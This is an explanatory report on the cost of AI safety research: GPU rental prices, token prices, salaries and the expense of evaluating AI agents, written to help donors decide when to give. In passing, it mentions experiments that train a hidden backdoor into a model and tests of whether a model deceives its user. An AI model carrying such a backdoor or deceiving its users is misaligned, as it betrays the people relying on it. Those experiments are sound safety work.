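# The rising cost of AI safety research: compute, access to models, and salaries

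## What safety research buys, and what it means for a dollar to buy less

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Charities, governments and AI companies pay for it, and most of the money goes on salaries, computing time and the use of AI models. A donor deciding when to give $100,000 needs to know whether it would pay for as much safety research in two years as it would now.

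Donors disagree about when to give. The philosopher Will MacAskill has advised large donors to invest most of their money and give it away later, partly because grants could then buy the work of AI systems that fully replace human labour. Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, replied that organisations need years to grow, whatever their budgets, and that donors should give far more before 2030. One part of the dispute is the factual question of what research costs and whether that cost is rising or falling.

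### The work and its inputs

MATS, a fellowship that trains people for the field, describes empirical safety research as hands-on work training, probing and measuring real models. It describes theoretical work as relying mainly on reasoning and proof, and theorists hope to find concepts that will outlast today's models. Policy researchers study how governments and companies should govern AI, and MATS's *Policy and Governance* page lists memos, regulatory comments and comparative analyses as typical products. These categories overlap. For example, one theory group in the fellowship tests its ideas with experiments on frontier models and on tiny "fruit-fly" ones. Theorists and policy analysts need little beyond a salary and a desk, so the cost of their work depends mostly on pay. Empirical researchers also need compute for their projects, which are mainly evaluations, interpretability and training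 experiments.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. Many evaluators now test agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines agents as doing this with relatively little human intervention. An agent might read some files, write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. Every step costs money, because companies charge by the token, a unit of text that OpenAI puts at about three quarters of an English word. They also charge for the reasoning a model produces before it answers, even when the customer can't see it. Since the same model may succeed at one attempt and fail at the next, evaluators run each task several times. Running 200 tasks five times each, at 100,000 tokens per attempt, would use 100 million tokens. Restarting the evaluation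 to fix a mistake in the set-up would use more.

Some evaluations need human test subjects. In an uplift study, researchers measure how much a model increases a would-be attacker's capabilities, typically by giving the model to one group of participants and only ordinary tools to another. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists such studies among the priorities for biological and chemical security. Evaluators also hire skilled people to attempt the same tasks as the models, to get a human score for comparison.

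Interpretability researchers try to work out how a model arrives at its outputs by examining the numbers inside it. For this they need the model's parameters, or weights, which AI companies usually don't release for their frontier models (the most capable models at a given time). Researchers outside the companies mostly use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download but which trail the frontier by some months. The download is free, but to run the model, researchers rent graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most AI models run. They pay by the GPU-hour, which is one hour's use of one chip, so running eight chips for 24 hours uses 192 GPU-hours. The price per GPU-hour depends on the type of chip; researchers often rent Nvidia's H100 and its newer B200.

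In a training experiment, the researcher changes a model and looks at what happens. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) invited applications for one line of work in which researchers train a hidden fault, or "backdoor", into a model, then test whether standard safety methods can catch or remove it. Here too the computing cost is mostly for GPU-hours, and it grows with the number of variants. Testing every combination of three model sizes, four training recipes and five random starting points takes sixty training runs. Some experiments also need human ratings or human-written sample answers, which specialist companies sell.

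All of these projects need staff to design the experiments, maintain the software and interpret the results. Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, offered to cover much the same expenses: salaries, paid access to frontier models, rented computing and the services of companies that generate human data. It expected most grants to fall between $50,000 and $5 million, so the donor's $100,000 is a small grant for the field. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* adds equipment and office space to the list.

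### Price times quantity

The cost of a project is the price of each input multiplied by the quantity the project uses, added up over all the inputs:

C = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₙqₙ

Here C is the total cost, each p is the price of an input (dollars per GPU-hour, say), and each q is the quantity of that input. The equation is true by definition. It is useful because a bill can rise through higher prices or larger quantities, and people who complain of rising costs often don't say which they mean.

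Suppose a team's evaluation of the newest models costs $100,000 today, and two years later the team wants to evaluate whatever models are newest by then. Suppose also that every price, including salaries, has fallen in the meantime. That is hardly realistic for salaries, but it keeps the example simple.

| Input | Price now | Quantity now | Cost now | Price in two years | Quantity in two years | Cost in two years |
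|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff (months) | $10,000 | 7 | $70,000 | $9,500 | 8 | $76,000 |
| Chips (GPU-hours) | $3 | 5,000 | $15,000 | $2 | 10,000 | $20,000 |
| Paid model use (millions of tokens) | $10 | 1,000 | $10,000 | $5 | 6,000 | $30,000 |
| Human test subjects (hours) | $50 | 100 | $5,000 | $45 | 200 | $9,000 |
| Total | | | $100,000 | | | $135,000 |

The bill goes up by 35% although nothing on it has become more expensive. The newer models can attempt longer tasks, which use more tokens per attempt, take the human subjects more time, and give the staff more output to read. At the new prices, the old quantities would cost $86,000, which is 14% less than the original bill. The larger quantities then raise that amount by 57%.

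Biomedical funders have dealt with this problem for much longer. In *National Institutes of Health research project grant inflation 1998 to 2021*, Lauer, Wang and Roychowdhury gave three reasons why a grant might cost more than before. Prices may have risen across the economy, the prices of research inputs in particular may have risen, or the agency may have chosen to buy something different. They illustrated the third with a car-rental firm that buys ten mid-size sedans one year and ten luxury sedans the next, and so spends more even without inflation. After adjusting NIH grants for input prices and the changing mix of projects, they found no remaining trend in cost over time.

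The comparison is imperfect because the rental firm could have kept buying ordinary sedans, whereas a team whose job is to test new models has to test them. If the new models take six times as many tokens, the team can avoid using the extra tokens only by giving up that job.

### Three costs that can move apart

Whether a dollar buys less research depends on what we hold constant. The three reasonable choices are the inputs, the study, and how much we learn from the study about the newest models.

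Economists track the cost of a fixed list of inputs with an input price index, which is the list's cost in one year divided by its cost in a base year. In the example, the same staff time, GPU-hours, tokens and test subjects would later cost $86,000, which gives an index of 0.86. An index can also show that a budget has lost buying power even though it has grown. The budget of the US National Cancer Institute (NCI) rose from $4.59 billion in 2003 to $7.10 billion in 2023, but its buying power fell by 13% because the prices of research inputs rose faster. However, a price index leaves out any improvement in how researchers use what they buy. Lauer and colleagues say that the biomedical index takes no account of efficiency gains or changes in priorities.

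A team repeating the same study needs the same measurement but can use different inputs to get it. Two years later, a smaller model may perform as well as the old one did at a fraction of the price per token, and a coding agent may write much of the test software. If the repeat takes five months of staff time and 4,000 GPU-hours, with tokens at $1 per million and everything else unchanged, it costs $61,000. Much of the saving on tokens comes from a fall in the price at fixed capability, which is the cost of getting a given level of performance from whichever model is cheapest at the time. The team can substitute another model only if the study was about a level of capability. If it was about one particular model, the team needs that model, and the company that made it may have withdrawn it.

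The table also gives the cost of a study that is still informative about the newest models, $135,000. The donor's $100,000, given in two years, would buy 16% more of the old inputs. It would pay for the old study more than one and a half times over, but for only about three quarters of a study of the newest models. A study with three quarters of the funding can be worth much less than three quarters of a full one. A team can run fewer attempts per task and accept a wider margin of error, but an uplift study with too few participants may detect nothing.

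The figures are invented, but there is reason to expect the costs to separate this way. In a short talk, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier (2025) described two trends. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, do better on many tasks the more computing they use. Meanwhile, the price of any given level of performance drops quickly once some model has reached it. An evaluator who wants to know what the newest model can do must let it work for as long as a determined user would, at the newest model's prices. If the evaluator stops early to save money, the test understates what the model can do. Last year's level of performance, by contrast, is cheap. Cottier warned that an ability that is expensive to test today may soon be cheap for everyone to use, so a tester who waits for the price to fall will learn about it late.

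How much this should worry a donor depends on how well findings from older or smaller models apply to the newest ones. Some researchers bet that they apply well. Open Philanthropy asked for work on "toy models", small simplified systems that share some important feature with large ones, in the hope that the lessons would help with large models. If they do, much safety research can benefit from the falling cost of repeating old studies, and a dollar given later may buy more. If new dangers appear mainly in the most capable models, researchers have to study those models, and the rising cost matters more. Each is probably true of some projects. Research on how a network stores facts can use an old model for years, while a test of whether next month's release helps people break into computer networks has to run on that release.

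The cost per useful result is total spending divided by the number of findings that other researchers or companies can use. If each project costs $100,000 and two in five produce such a finding, each finding costs $250,000. Even with no change in prices, that figure would fall if researchers chose better projects and rise if they had already answered the easy questions.

### What the evidence can show

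No single kind of evidence covers the whole sum. Market prices for chips and tokens supply some of the prices (p) in the equation but none of the quantities (q). Estimating the quantities requires itemised costs of actual evaluations and experiments, and many of these omit salaries, failed runs, or both. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS asks researchers to disclose whether a project used more computing than the reported experiments did. *ThinkSafe* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, meets this request only loosely. Its checklist answers "yes" to the question about computing resources on the ground that the paper names its chips, two H100s, and compares running times, but the answer does not mention preliminary or failed runs.

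Some inputs to safety research have no price. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), safety testers described sharing a single connection to an unreleased model, with a cap on how fast they could use it and sometimes only days to finish. A larger grant would not have bought them more time. Evidence of such limits comes from companies' access terms.

Pay appears in company filings and nonprofit budgets. The filings rarely separate safety researchers from other employees, and they include stock-based compensation, recorded at an accounting value that may be far from what the employee eventually gets. Surveys can show which shortages researchers feel most, but naming computing as the bottleneck doesn't show how much more work an extra GPU-hour would produce. Productivity studies are relevant to the staff row of the table, since AI assistance might cut the months a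 project needs. However, many of these studies follow programmers, and safety researchers spend much of their time on work other than programming.

Economic models of whether to give now or later combine such quantities into advice about timing, and that advice can be no better than the models' assumptions. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes its model as a toy and lists among its simplifications the assumption that extra money immediately produces extra research.

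## Market prices for chips and for the use of AI models

Researchers who run models themselves mostly rent their chips, and the price depends heavily on the rental terms. A customer renting on demand pays for each hour of use and can stop at any time. Spot capacity is spare capacity that a provider sells at a discount and may take back at short notice, so it suits jobs that save their progress and can restart. Under a contract, the customer commits to months or years and pays for every hour, even when the chips are idle.

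Contracts make up most of the market by value, according to *The Great GPU Shortage*, a report by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. AI companies dominate the four- and five-year contracts, which can cover tens of thousands of chips. Small safety teams are more likely to rent by the hour, and some pay less than the market price because they have donated credits or grants of computing time.

The big general-purpose clouds (Amazon, Google and Microsoft) charge higher on-demand prices than specialist companies that rent out little except GPUs. *AquiLLM* (2026), a paper on AI tools for research groups, compared providers' price pages in September 2026 and found on-demand H100s at roughly $2 to $3.50 an hour from specialists and $7 to $11 from the big clouds. Customers who accept spot capacity can avoid most of that difference. *Spotlight* (2026), a paper on training models with spot chips,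 calculated that the big clouds' H100s averaged $10.08 an hour on demand and $2.87 on spot in June.

IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) lists on-demand prices from $1.99 to $12.29 per GPU-hour. A project that needs 10,000 GPU-hours would cost $19,900 at the lowest price and $122,900 at the highest. The lowest price is for a single chip on a third party's machine, while the highest is for part of an eight-chip machine at Microsoft. But a researcher studying a small open-weight model may need only the single chip, in which case the choice of provider affects the cost more than a year or two of price changes.

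The cheapest way to rent chips also depends on how steadily a team uses them. Ten thousand GPU-hours could mean one chip running for nearly 14 months or 64 chips running for six and a half days, and a one-year contract suits only the first. In spring 2026 such a contract cost about $2.35 per GPU-hour, while the specialist provider Nebius charged $2.95 on demand. The contract therefore saved money only if a team used its chip at least 80% of the time.

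### How analysts build a price index

Contract prices are usually private, so SemiAnalysis collects them by survey. Each month it asks more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers what they are paying or charging, and publishes the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile. It compares the answers with actual transactions, including some it arranged itself. It also sells its data to investors, so it knows the market well but has a commercial interest in it.

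The firm also publishes a composite index, which it updates hourly. According to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the index averages prices from many providers, giving more weight to the big clouds. The software rejects implausible jumps and temporarily reuses a provider's last price if the current one is missing. For the H100, SemiAnalysis blends the survey results into the same series.

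Other analysts work only from public listings. *Robustness Evaluation of GPU Cloud Pricing Benchmarks under Incomplete Observations* (2026) uses past listings from Vast.ai, a marketplace where owners offer idle chips. It sorts the offers for each type of chip into up to six groups, by the size of the machine and whether it is in a data centre. The day's price is the median across the groups, if at least three groups have a valid quote.

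Offers disappear from a listing when someone takes them, which can distort the index. Suppose four groups have quotes of $2.00, $2.40, $3.00 and $3.60, which gives a median of $2.70. If customers rent everything in the cheapest group, the median of the remaining three is $3.00. The index has risen by 11% although no owner has raised a price. An analyst can guess the missing quote, but as the paper acknowledges, there is no record of the true price to compare the guess with.

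Posted on-demand prices can stay the same while the market changes. SemiAnalysis explains that providers leave these prices alone for long periods and let the share of chips in use rise and fall instead. When providers do change them, they often follow the contract market. An index that relies on posted prices can therefore fail to show a shortage for months.

### The rent of an H100 since 2023

The two SemiAnalysis series give this history. The last column prices a project of 10,000 GPU-hours at the middle of the contract range.

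| Period | Composite index, per hour | One-year contracts, per hour | 10,000 GPU-hours on contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 | $29,750 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $2.20–2.50 | $23,500 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 | $20,000 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $1.80–2.10 | $19,500 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 | $17,000 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–2.05 | $17,750 |
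| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 | $23,500 |

Both series fell for two years as more chips reached the market. In June 2025 Amazon cut its on-demand H100 price by 44%, and the composite index, which gives heavy weight to the big cloud providers, fell to $2.79 in July.

After October 2025, the middle of the contract range rose 38%, from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour by March 2026, while the composite index hardly moved. A team with $17,000 could have rented 10,000 hours in October but only about 7,200 in March. The contract series is the better guide to these months because SemiAnalysis found that on-demand H100s had sold out by February, and a posted price means little when no chips are available at that price. When its staff asked providers for 64 H100s or similar chips, half had none. Even so, the March rental price had only returned to its spring 2024 level, so whether H100s appear to be getting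 more expensive or cheaper depends on the base year.

Before late 2025, most observers expected H100 rents to keep falling as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which include the B200, replaced the H100. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise in rents mainly to demand from coding agents and from users of open-weight models. Memory prices had also risen several-fold, which made new servers so expensive that some companies delayed or dropped plans to buy them. AI companies were renewing the leases on their old H100s, which kept those chips off the market.

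Rents kept rising into the autumn. Scott (2026), in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*, reported that Nebius raised its on-demand prices again on October 1. An hour on an H100 there now cost $4.50, up from $2.95 in May, which would raise the cost of the 10,000-hour project from $29,500 to $45,000. IntuitionLabs found the same $4.50 on the company's price list. It also found that Runpod, a specialist provider, had raised one H100 price from $3.29 to $3.99 since August, and that Amazon had raised the price of capacity booked in advance from $5.19 to $5.97. But Microsoft's list prices had not changed since early 2024 or before.

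Price comparisons depend on accurate price lists. Some price-tracking sites give Amazon's on-demand H100 price as about $3.90 an hour, but IntuitionLabs found $6.88 on Amazon's own list. At that price, a budget based on the lower figure would cover little more than half the planned hours.

By November 22, H100 rents had risen nearly 60% in a year, according to the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026). Nvidia's share price had almost halved since October. The newspaper mentioned the view that tight credit might explain the higher rents. That explanation would fit with the delayed server purchases earlier in the year.

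### Signs of a fall in late November 2026

Within days, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of chips. The Information found that rents on multi-year contracts for some of the most advanced chips had dropped by 30% to 40% within weeks, according to the Chinese news agency 财联社 in *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026). The agency attributed the drop to a new American export order, which had left more chips on the home market, and to expensive credit and construction delays at data centres, which had reduced AI companies' demand for rented chips. In early December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that some AI companies seemed to have committed to more servers than they could use.

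SpaceX, which rents out chips from its own data centres, cut its price for small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) gives nearly the same figures, $15.50 and about $11. Elon Musk confirmed the cut but said that rents for the large clusters used to train models were still rising.

*Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that, outside the big cloud providers, the rental price of a B200 rose by 10.9% over the month and that of an H100 by 6.7%, but it does not name the index used. In data from Ornn, a rental platform, the on-demand B200 price fell by 8.8% between November 8 and 24. Both B200 figures could be right if the first compares monthly averages. For example, if the price averaged $5.00 in October, reached $5.80 on November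 8 and then fell by 8.8%, it would still be $5.29 on November 24, and the November average would be well above October's. The two sources may also cover different providers.

The fall in rents may matter less to a safety team than one would expect from the headlines, because the reported cuts are mostly for Blackwell chips and the deepest are in multi-year contracts, which few small teams sign. H100 rents could also fall if AI companies give up their old chips along with the new ones, but one month of mixed figures is too little evidence of that. Rents fell for two years, rose for one and have been mixed for a few weeks, so the donor from the previous section, who is deciding whether to give now or in two years, has no good reason to assume that they will go either way.

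Hourly prices are hard to compare across chips because some chips do more work in an hour than others. In spring 2026 the composite indexes stood at about $2.80 an hour for an H100 and $3.68 for a B200, so the B200 was cheaper for any job it could finish in less than about three quarters of the H100's time. SemiAnalysis reports that newer systems are best for running the largest models, while the H100 can still be the best value for training. A researcher who can move to newer chips may pay less for the same computation even in a year when the rent of every chip has gone up.

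### The price of a given level of performance

Researchers who use a company's model over the internet pay for tokens instead of chips. Companies post one price per million tokens for the text a customer sends and usually a higher one for the text the model writes. They also give discounts, for example on jobs that can wait.

The price of a token is a poor measure of the cost of using AI, because one model may need far fewer tokens than another to answer the same question, or may answer it better. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) therefore measures the cost of reaching a given test score, or the price at fixed capability. For five tests in mathematics, science and games of skill, the research group Epoch AI worked out the cheapest way to reach each score at different times over three years. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter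 on average, which leaves about 8% of the original cost after a year, a roughly 13-fold fall.

Their main example is GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, scoring 75% cost about 30 cents a question with a new reasoning model from OpenAI. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop. At the average rate of 13-fold a year, the cost would have fallen only about 47-fold in 18 months. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest this is because a company can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. An evaluator repeating last year's study can therefore expect a large saving, but most of the fall in cost for a three-year-old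 study has already happened.

The rate also depends on the test. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reports that costs on one hard mathematics test changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in the middle of 2026. An earlier study by Epoch AI found falls of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found 5- to 10-fold, while CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, which used measured costs per task, put the latest annual fall at about 30-fold. Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026) gives the full analysis behind the 13-fold figure. A donor could reasonably use 13 as a middle value, but it isn't reliable for any particular study.

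These estimates all track the price of the cheapest model that is good enough. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measured prices across the whole market and found a much slower decline. Zhu gathered 21,024 list prices and combined many test scores into one measure of capability for each model. A regression estimated how prices changed from month to month with capability held constant, a method economists call a hedonic index. Between January 2025 and July 2026, quality-adjusted prices per token fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from about 10% to about 59%. The index didn't fall at all during the first seven months of 2026.

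Part of the gap arises because the two figures measure different things. Epoch's figure applies to a customer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model, and it includes savings from models that need fewer tokens. Zhu's figure describes the general relation between list price and capability for a fixed number of tokens. Zhu also tried to estimate the price of a completed task and found no clear decline, but that estimate included only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's list of the cheapest, too few to refute Epoch's result.

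A harder problem for both methods is that test questions may have leaked into the models' training data. Leaked questions inflate a model's score, so a cheap new model may appear to match an expensive old one when it doesn't. Zhu found signs of leakage in six of the tests that anchor the capability measure. Excluding them hardly changed the ranking of the models, but under two of the three statistical treatments it reduced the estimated fall in price by 0.40 to 0.51 log units, which is most of the fall under one of those two. Leaked questions could also inflate Epoch's estimate, since it relies on test scores.

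Investors may also be paying for part of the fall in prices. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, objected that AI companies have been running at a loss and that some of the fall comes from a subsidy. A safety researcher saves the money either way, but a donor who plans to give in two years can't count on the subsidy lasting.

### What the newest models cost

Customers get more capability for their money as new models come out, but a researcher who must test the latest model still pays roughly the same price per token. Zhu found that a new model usually arrives at a price close to that of the models it surpasses, and that its price changes little afterwards. Over the 19 months Zhu studied, the average list price of the models on sale rose by about 7% a year.

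So price changes may differ widely among researchers who buy tokens. The table applies the annual rates to a $10,000 token bill. In the rows from Zhu, the number of tokens stays the same.

| What the study needs | Source of the rate | Change in a year | Bill a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model as before | Zhu, each model's own list price | −7% | $9,300 |
| A typical model of equal capability | Zhu, quality-adjusted prices | −40% | $6,000 |
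| The cheapest way to reach the same score | Roodman and Bye | −92% | $770 |
| A typical current model | Zhu, average price of models on sale | +7% | $10,700 |

The last row is an average over all models with test scores, many of them small, so it is only a rough guide to the price of the best models, which cost far more. In early 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2, then among the most capable models, had a list price of $14 per million tokens, according to the website Live in the Future. The company's small GPT-5 nano cost $0.40 per million and outperformed GPT-4, its best model of 2023, on the published tests. A researcher studying abilities at the level of GPT-4 could therefore pay one thirty-fifth as much per token as one testing GPT-5.2.

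Average prices paid are a poor guide for a tester who needs the best models. EconoTimes reported that the average price of paid model use, weighted by the number of tokens, was 39% lower in November 2026 than in October. Use had risen by 79%, including more use of Tencent's Hy4 Flash and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. Many customers had probably moved to cheap models, which would lower the average even if the price of the best models had not changed.

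The 200-task evaluation in the previous section used 100 million tokens. At early 2026 prices, those tokens cost $1,400 with GPT-5.2 and $40 with GPT-5 nano, both small amounts compared with a month's salary. But this assumes 100,000 tokens per attempt, and an agent working for hours on a hard task may use many times more. If each attempt takes 10 million tokens, the same evaluation with GPT-5.2 costs $140,000 at the same price per token. Similarly, a chip rental price of $2.35 an hour isn't enough to estimate the cost of an experiment without knowing how many runs it will need before one of them works.

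## What it costs to evaluate AI agents

Most public rankings of AI agents give scores without costs. In April 2026 the EvalEval Coalition, a group that promotes shared formats for evaluation data, gathered published cost figures in Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. The article's main example is *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a paper that compares models on the same benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks) and lists each agent's cost beside its accuracy. The team spent about $40,000 testing nine models on nine benchmarks. This covered 21,730 runs, each a single attempt at one task, at an average of about $1.84 per run.

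Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, counted $46,000 for 242 complete passes through the leaderboard's benchmarks, an average of about $190 a pass, with a wide range. The table gives Ndzomga's figures for four of them.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Tasks | Median cost of a pass | Highest cost of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | Customer service | 50 | $22 | $180 |
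| GAIA | General research questions | 165 | $140 | $2,829 |
| SWE-bench Verified (subset) | Software repairs | 50 | $163 | $1,600 |
| Online Mind2Web | Errands on websites | 300 | $276 | $1,610 |

The cost of evaluating an agent depends on the model's price, the number of tokens it uses, and its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and controls when it retries. A software repair cost 8 cents with DeepSeek R1 and as much as $32 with Claude Opus 4.1. Spending more doesn't reliably lead to a better score. On Online Mind2Web, one combination of model and scaffold cost $1,577 and got 40% of the tasks right, while another cost $171 and got 42%.

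Longer tasks cost far more. In PaperBench, an agent has to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, with 12 hours on a rented chip for each. Hugging Face estimates that the tokens for OpenAI's o1 model cost $400 a paper, or $8,000 for all 20. Another model grades the work against 8,316 criteria, which adds $1,320, and chip rental brings the total to about $9,500. Grading with o1 instead would cost about $16,600, roughly twice as much as the agent's tokens. Because many groups could not afford the full benchmark, OpenAI built a version that costs about $4,200 and leaves out running the code.

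These figures all cover a single attempt at each task, but agents are unreliable. On one customer-service benchmark, performance can drop from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when the agent has to succeed on all eight of eight attempts. Running everything eight times would raise the leaderboard's bill from $40,000 to about $320,000, and the bill for one PaperBench evaluation to about $76,000. By April the leaderboard's team had stopped adding models so that it could work on reliability. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyses a later version of the data, with 29,923 runs and 54 models. Only nine of the models appear on every benchmark, and the paper attributes the missing model-benchmark combinations to the expense.

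These figures may not match the cost of safety evaluations. The leaderboard's benchmarks cover coding, web browsing, science and customer service, and none tests whether a model behaves safely. PaperBench is more relevant to safety, since models that can do AI research might speed up AI progress dangerously, but it also measures ability. A test of whether a model deceives its user might need only a short conversation, or it might need an agent to work for hours before it has a reason to lie.

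Several of the prices are also for older models. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 555 business tasks, reports costs for newer models. One pass through the tasks cost $191 with Claude Opus 5, which completed 82.7% of them, and $4.77 with GPT-5.6 Luna, which completed 80.7%. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cost $16.12. These figures exclude the cost of the models that simulate users and grade the results. Evaluating agents on tasks like these has become cheap because small models can now do them. The large bills come from tasks that only the best models can do, or that no model can do yet.

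### Why agent tests are hard to shorten

Evaluators can make question-and-answer tests much cheaper. HELM, a large benchmark that Stanford researchers released in 2022, cost up to $10,926 per model. According to Hugging Face, later researchers cut its computing by 100 to 200 times and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. Others reduced a test of 14,000 questions to 100 and estimated the full score with an error of about 2%. Such large cuts are possible because most questions do little to separate the models. Dropping a question that nearly every model gets right, or nearly every model gets wrong, hardly affects the ranking.

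Agent benchmarks leave much less room for cutting tasks. The ones in Ndzomga's study contain between 45 and 307 tasks, and each task is long and has an outcome that depends partly on luck. A subset of tasks that ranked last year's agents correctly may also misrank agents that use a new scaffold.

Ndzomga kept only the tasks that earlier agents had passed 30% to 70% of the time, because these give the most information about an agent's ability. Under a standard statistical model, the information from one attempt is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's probability of passing the task. This is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5, 0.21 when *p* is 0.3, and less than 0.05 when *p* is 0.05. A task that an agent passes 5% of the time therefore gives about a fifth as much information as one it passes half the time. The filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, making benchmarks 1.8 to 3.3 times smaller,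 though Hugging Face reports 2 to 3.5 times.

Ndzomga then checked whether small subsets of tasks could replace the full benchmarks. Even with unfamiliar scaffolds, the best subsets ranked about 90% of pairs of agents correctly. They were much worse at predicting the scores themselves. They explained 90% of the variation in scores in the easiest check, but only 65% with unfamiliar scaffolds.

For a lot of safety work, rankings are the wrong thing to preserve. A government that wants to know whether a model can break into a company's network needs to know how far the model gets, and learns little from its rank. The filter also removes the tasks that most agents fail, where a new danger would first show up. Ndzomga recommends returning to the full benchmark when capabilities make a major jump, and safety testers are mostly interested in those jumps.

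Benchmarks that require the agent to train its own models offer almost no room to cut costs. One pass through MLE-Bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions, takes 1,800 GPU-hours because each attempt lasts 24 hours. The GPU time and tokens together cost about $5,500.

### How many tokens a fair test needs

Evaluators usually limit the tokens an agent may use on a task and count running out as a failure. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied how many of these failures were due to the limit rather than the model's ability. Its *More compute, more capability* summarises this work on test-time compute, the computing a model uses while it works on a task.

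The main experiment in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested three successive models from OpenAI and three from Anthropic on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Each model made ten attempts at each task, with limits ranging from 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt. When the record of an attempt grew too long, the model replaced the older part with a summary. It could submit up to 999 answers, and in half of the attempts it learned after each answer whether it was right. The paper also uses results from two earlier cybersecurity tests: a set of 71 hacking challenges, with a limit of 50 million tokens each, and a simulated network called The Last Ones, with a limit of 100 million.

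One attempt at every task in the study's five main benchmarks could use up to 5.5 billion tokens, and ten attempts with each of six models could use up to 329 billion. At a hypothetical average price of $1 per million tokens, which allows for the discounts companies give on text a model has already read, the tokens would have cost at most $329,000. The actual cost was lower because attempts with feedback ended as soon as the model got the answer right.

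The extra tokens helped much more on some tests than on others. Going from the usual limit to AISI's higher one raised scores by about 12 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and by about the same on FrontierMath, although the team used only 12 FrontierMath problems. It raised scores by 1.3 and 0.3 points on the two software benchmarks and by 0.3 on the medical one. AISI's summary reports a larger software gain, about 25%, but for an increase from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The most generous published limits for the two software benchmarks were already about 7 million and 16 million tokens, so evaluators who use those limits are already paying for the tokens that produce most of that gain.

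Token limits made more difference in cybersecurity. About 8% of the hacking challenges required at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some took up to 50 million. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. There may be no budget at which an evaluator can be sure of seeing a model's best performance. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that agents kept improving as their budgets rose from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, although the gains from each tenfold increase eventually shrank.

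AISI also expressed its hacking results as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a chosen success rate, in this case 80%. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. The lower limit also understated the speed of progress. Over the past year, the horizon rose on a trend about 60% steeper at the higher limit, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens.

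Longer tasks need more tokens, and AISI estimated how many more. The researchers took 78 hacking challenges and 211 software tasks from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI agents can do. For each task they found the smallest number of tokens with which any agent had succeeded, and compared it with the time the task takes a person. The two follow a power law:

tokens = *k* × (human time)ᵃ

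Here *k* is a constant, and the exponent *a* is between about 0.7 and 1.0. If *a* is 1, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens, and if *a* is 0.7, it needs about five times as many. AISI also gives a rule of thumb of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. These figures are only a loose guide because they rise faster than the fitted law, under which an hour-long task should need at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task.

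### How fast the need for tokens is growing

Combining AISI's power law with the growth rate of horizons gives a rough forecast of what it will take to test future models. The calculation below uses results from AISI and METR, but neither organisation made it.

METR's staff found that time horizons on their largely software tasks are now doubling about every 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). At that rate, the newest models can do tasks about ten times as long after a year (2^3.33 ≈ 10). If the tokens needed are proportional to task length (an exponent of 1), a task at the frontier needs about ten times as many tokens each year. With an exponent of 0.7, it needs about five times as many (10^0.7 ≈ 5). Over the donor's two years, the tokens needed for such a task would grow about 25-fold to 100-fold.

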